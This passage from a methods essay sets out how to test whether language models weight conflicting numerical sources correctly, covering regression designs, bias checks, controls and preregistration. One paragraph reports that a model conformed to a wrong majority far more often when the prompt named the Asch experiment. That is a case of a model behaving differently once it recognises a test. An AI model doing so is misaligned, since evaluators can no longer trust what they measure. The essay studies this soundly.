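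Some sets of standard errors also make it easier to tell whether a model averages its sources or copies the best one. With errors of 2, 4 and 10, a perfect average has a standard error of 1.8, barely below the 2.0 from copying the best source. With three errors of 4, averaging lowers the standard error from 4 to 2.3. Scarfe re-examined a well-known experiment on judging height by sight and touch and found the same problem. At three of its four noise levels, the data could not visibly separate people who combined the two senses from people who used only the better one.

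Scarfe proposes simulating the whole experiment first. For the car question, the researcher would write short programs that each follow one rule: average equally, weight by inverse variance, take the median, copy the most precise source, or switch at random. If the planned analysis can't distinguish these programs from one another, it can't show which one a language model resembles.

### A regression for all the weights

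Moving one figure at a time gives one weight at a time. It is more efficient to give every figure a high and a low value, use all the combinations, and fit one regression:

estimate = c + w₀m + (w₁ + a₁)x₁ + (w₂ + a₂)x₂ + (w₃ + a₃)x₃ + noise.

The x terms are the three figures, and the w terms are their weights. The prior, m, is the model's average answer to the same question without documents, and w₀ is its weight. Each a term is the amount that a document's place in the prompt adds to its weight. There is one a term for each place, and the three add up to zero. The researcher has to vary the order of the documents to estimate them. The constant, c, captures any general tendency to answer high or low. The questions must cover quantities with different priors, or the regression can't separate w₀m from c.

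If the model averages its sources and its prior, the four weights add up to 1 and c is zero. The regression assumes that a figure's weight stays the same however far the figure is from the others. Plotting the estimates for four or five values of each figure, instead of two, would show whether that is true.

The number of runs depends on how much the answers vary. If they have a standard deviation of s on the same prompt, and the researcher moves a figure by d and runs each version n times, the measured weight has a standard error of

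s√(2/n) / d.

With s = 3, d = 10 and n = 20, the standard error is 0.09, which is enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.03. Distinguishing 0.06 from 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 would take 1,800 runs of each version. If all combinations of the figures are tested, every run counts towards every weight. With three figures there are eight combinations, and five runs of each, 40 in total, measure all three weights as precisely as 40 runs devoted to each one.

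More runs can't make up for too few questions. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) notes that repeated samples from one fixed prompt are independent, but become correlated when a researcher pools them across prompts to make a claim about the model. Suppose a researcher runs each of 50 questions 20 times, and results from the same question have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for shared errors, those 1,000 answers are worth about 95 independent ones. Running each question 100 times would raise this only to 99, so new questions are a better use of the money.

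Studies of people face the same problem, because each participant gives many answers. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* uses a mixed-effects regression, which allows each participant a different baseline. The study then compares people's final accuracy with that of a Bayesian model that combines the advice optimally. A test of a language model could use the same kind of regression, with a separate baseline, and preferably separate weights, for each question.

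### One check for each property

Each property of a correct weighting implies how the estimate should respond to a particular change. The tests in the table start from the same three documents, for which the correct estimate is 42.1.

| Change | Correct estimate | Estimate after a typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Put the documents in all six orders | 42.1 every time | 49.0 to 56.5 (half the weight goes to the last document and a quarter to each of the others) |
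| Replace each figure by 100 minus that figure | 57.9 | 51.0 (half the weight goes to the highest figure and a quarter to each of the others) |
| Halve the stated error of the 70, from 10 to 5 | 44.5 | 42.1 (no response to the new error) |
| Swap the stated errors of the 40 and the 70, and add track records that show the real ones | 42.1 | 64.4 (belief in the stated errors) |
| Give all three an error of 4, then add either a copy of the 70 or an independent survey that also found 70 | 52.0 with the copy, 56.5 with the new survey | 56.5 with both |
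| Say that the 70 comes from 14 of 20 households and has an error of 0.5 | 42.1 | 67.9 (belief in the impossible error) |
| Give the 70 an error of 2, but say that it includes the suburbs | 41.2 | 54.0 (averaging despite the different definition) |

Testing every order of the documents is practical with three documents, which have six possible orders, but not with ten, which have more than 3.6 million. Ten rotations of the list are enough to put each of the ten documents in every position once. In their experiment with conflicting tables, Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger position bias had weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), and they conclude that their results may understate those preferences. This is a drawback of measuring choices, because a model that always picks the first table shows no preference between sources, whereas an estimate can still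 respond to a source in any position.

**High and low figures.** For a percentage, subtracting each figure from 100 has a natural meaning, because 60, 54 and 30 are the percentages of households without a car. The two answers should add up to 100. On a log scale, the equivalent is to divide a constant by each figure. With a constant of 2,500, the figures become 62.5, 54.3 and 35.7, and the two answers should multiply to 2,500. Doing both shows which scale a model uses:

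| Rule | Original figures | 100 minus each figure | 2,500 divided by each figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 52.0 | 48.0 (matches) | 50.9 (should be 48.1) |
| Geometric mean | 50.5 | 46.0 (should be 49.5) | 49.5 (matches) |

A model that fails both versions may treat high figures differently from low ones. It may also have a prior that did not change when the figures did, so this check works best with invented quantities. The standard errors must stay fixed in points for the raw version and scale with the figures for the log version.

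**Stated reliability.** *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides a human comparison from 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The advice's weight relative to the person's own opinion roughly doubled from the lowest to the highest. Under inverse-variance weighting, that is the right response if the better adviser's standard error is about 30% smaller. The descriptions in such studies seldom give enough information to check this, but numerical standard errors do.

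To find out whether a model follows stated or actual reliability, the researcher needs to show it a record of each source's past errors. Without a record, following the stated error is reasonable. *Trust in haptic assistance* describes a precedent in which people aimed at targets using visual and force cues, and the experimenters estimated the weights as regression slopes. Participants could learn how reliable the cues were from their errors, without being told. Nine of the ten weighted the visual cue significantly differently when its reliability changed. For a language model, a list of 20 past errors would be enough to estimate a source's typical error to within about 16%. The test should include prompts with only the stated error, prompts with only the record, and prompts where the two conflict.

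The same experiment should include both the copy and the independent survey, because a model could pass the copy test by discounting every extra document. Shao and colleagues cite a small effect of this kind, in which statements about sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

A test that uses impossible statistics should first show the model the flawed document on its own. In Pradhan and Goley's isolated test, the six models identified the impossible retention interval in 95 to 100% of cases, but no model identified the flaw in the advertising statistics more than 23% of the time. If a model can't find a flaw in isolation, the flaw's effect on its estimate shows a gap in the model's knowledge and little about how it weighs sources.

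The researcher should also report how much more a model discounts impossible statistics than valid ones. By that measure, some of Pradhan and Goley's prompts look like partial successes. The instruction to check the statistics lowered Opus 4.5's index by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by 0.05 for valid ones. The checklist lowered GPT-5.4's index by 0.22 and 0.04, respectively.

**Definitions.** A model could pass the last check in the table by ignoring whichever figure is furthest from the others. To rule this out, the document that includes the suburbs should give a figure close to the other two, such as 43, in half of the prompts. Changing that figure should still not affect the estimate. If the prompt asks about the whole metropolitan area instead, the model should rely only on the document that includes the suburbs.

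### Controls

Invented towns prevent a model from using a remembered answer, but real questions often concern quantities it knows something about, so a full test needs both. For known quantities, the correct weights must include one for the model's prior estimate, whose standard error can be estimated from its errors on similar questions asked without documents. Questions on which the model has partial knowledge would cover the cases between Bose's known facts and invented quantities.

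The researcher should run every check with reasoning on and off where the model allows it. With reasoning on, a model may treat three figures with standard errors as a textbook problem and calculate 42.1 exactly. That would show that it can apply the formula, but not that it uses similar weights when the same information appears in ordinary prose. Shao and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they replaced numerical correlations with descriptions. Some prompts should therefore give only sample sizes, or describe the surveys in words.

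Some models answer with a range or decline to give a number. Dropping these answers could bias the weights, because a model is probably more likely to give a range when the figures are far apart. Bose's program at first recorded refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise curly apostrophes. In one of the experiments, the refusal rate turned out to vary from 0 to 23.8% between conditions. The researcher should put ranges and refusals in their own categories and report how often each occurs.

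A separate version of the prompt can ask for a 95% range. The researcher knows the true value and can check how often the model's ranges contain it. With correct weights and reliable standard errors, the range for the car figures would be 38.6 to 45.5.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise the experiment. Bose tested this with Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant answers an easy question about the length of a line after several people give the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt presented the task as routine, but followed it in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. That rate was 39.2% when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models followed the majority in less than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

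Naming the experiment hardly affected anchoring in the same study, so its effect on source weights is hard to predict. The researcher could compare a routine request, one labelled as a test of how models weight sources, and one wrongly labelled as a test of reading comprehension. Bose suggests the wrong label to separate obeying a label from recognising a task, but has not tried it. A model might still recognise the routine request as a test. Fresh figures would at least keep it from repeating an answer it saw in training, so the real test should not use 40, 46 and 70.

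### One anchoring experiment in 2,430 versions

A researcher who runs this test has many choices to make, and most of them have no obvious right answer. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can matter. The demonstration measured the anchoring index in every combination of:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or neither)
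- three distances between the anchor and the answer
- three ways of presenting the anchor
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers (keep or remove them).

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions. The index ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to more than 1. A researcher could pick versions to report that models anchor like people, don't anchor, or move away from the anchor. They could even report "consistent" anchoring in three models from different families and present this as a robustness check.

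Some of Vaccaro's versions probably differ because anchoring itself differs, since it depends on whether a model knows the answer. Others may differ by chance, especially where the anchors are close together. The versions are not independent, because half of them reanalyse the same answers with a different outlier rule. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. But it shows that a result from one version, or from a few chosen after seeing the results, is weak evidence about models in general.

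Vaccaro's proposed remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before they collect data. In the template, researchers specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers, and the main statistical test. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs.

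According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone else knowing. This seems right, though anyone can repeat a cheap experiment with different choices, which is rarely possible with human participants. Preregistration can't stop a researcher from finding a version that works and then registering it. The template includes a question about pilot runs, which makes this harder to do without lying, but the question only helps if researchers answer truthfully.

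Any single registered version would still be arbitrary, so Vaccaro suggests registering a set of versions. For the weighting test, the set could cover four models, three wordings of the request, reasoning on and off, and two ways of handling ranges, for a total of 48 versions. The researcher would commit to reporting the focal source's weight in all 48 and one summary of those weights, such as the median. The plan should also specify whether the main analysis uses raw figures or logarithms. A pilot can measure how much the answers vary, as long as the plan says in advance how that variation will determine the number of runs.

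### Realized influence in groups of models

When models exchange estimates, a figure's influence also depends on who gets to read it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish exposure, which is what each model could read, from "realized influence", which is how much each source is supposed to count. They calculate a score for each source by multiplying the reader's exposure to it by its "social power", a measure of how central it is in the network. The influence of source j on reader i is

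scoreᵢⱼ^(1/β) / (sum of the same quantity over all of i's sources),

where β is the "attention width". Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, those are also their shares of influence. With β = 0.1, the first source gets 99%. With β = 10, the shares are 35%, 33% and 32%.

The software that runs the experiment sets β and uses the shares to build each prompt, so realized influence, despite its name, does not measure the model. The software adds messages in order of influence until they cover 90% of the total, and labels each one with its weight. In the example, the reader sees one message when β = 0.1 and all three when β = 10.

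In one task, 24 copies of a small Qwen model had to pool clues while the most central copy kept repeating a wrong answer. Accuracy was 0.64 higher with a wide β than with a narrow one, largely because with a narrow β most of the clues never reached the other copies' prompts. The failure therefore doesn't show that the copies gave those clues too little weight.

Liu and colleagues also compared their formula with the estimates that groups of models produced. In a numerical task, they predicted each group's final estimate as a weighted average of its members' starting figures. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in the final estimates, compared with 28% for a plain average, and the regression slope was 0.88. The formula therefore describes the group fairly well, but a withheld message can't influence its reader directly, and this alone could explain some of the fit. The result doesn't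 show that a model gives a message labeled "0.31" a weight of 0.31.

To test the calculated weight, a researcher could change one member's starting figure, record how much the group's final estimate changes, and compare the measured weight with the calculated one. Changing the label from 0.31 to 0.60 while showing the same messages would separate the effect of the label from the effect of leaving messages out.

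Liu and colleagues summarise a group's weights by an effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of sources when the weights are equal. It is a good guide to accuracy when the sources are equally reliable, but can mislead when they are not. The model in the car example, with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, has an effective sample size of 2.99 out of 3. The correct weights have an effective sample size of only 1.56, but their error variance is about a quarter of the model's.
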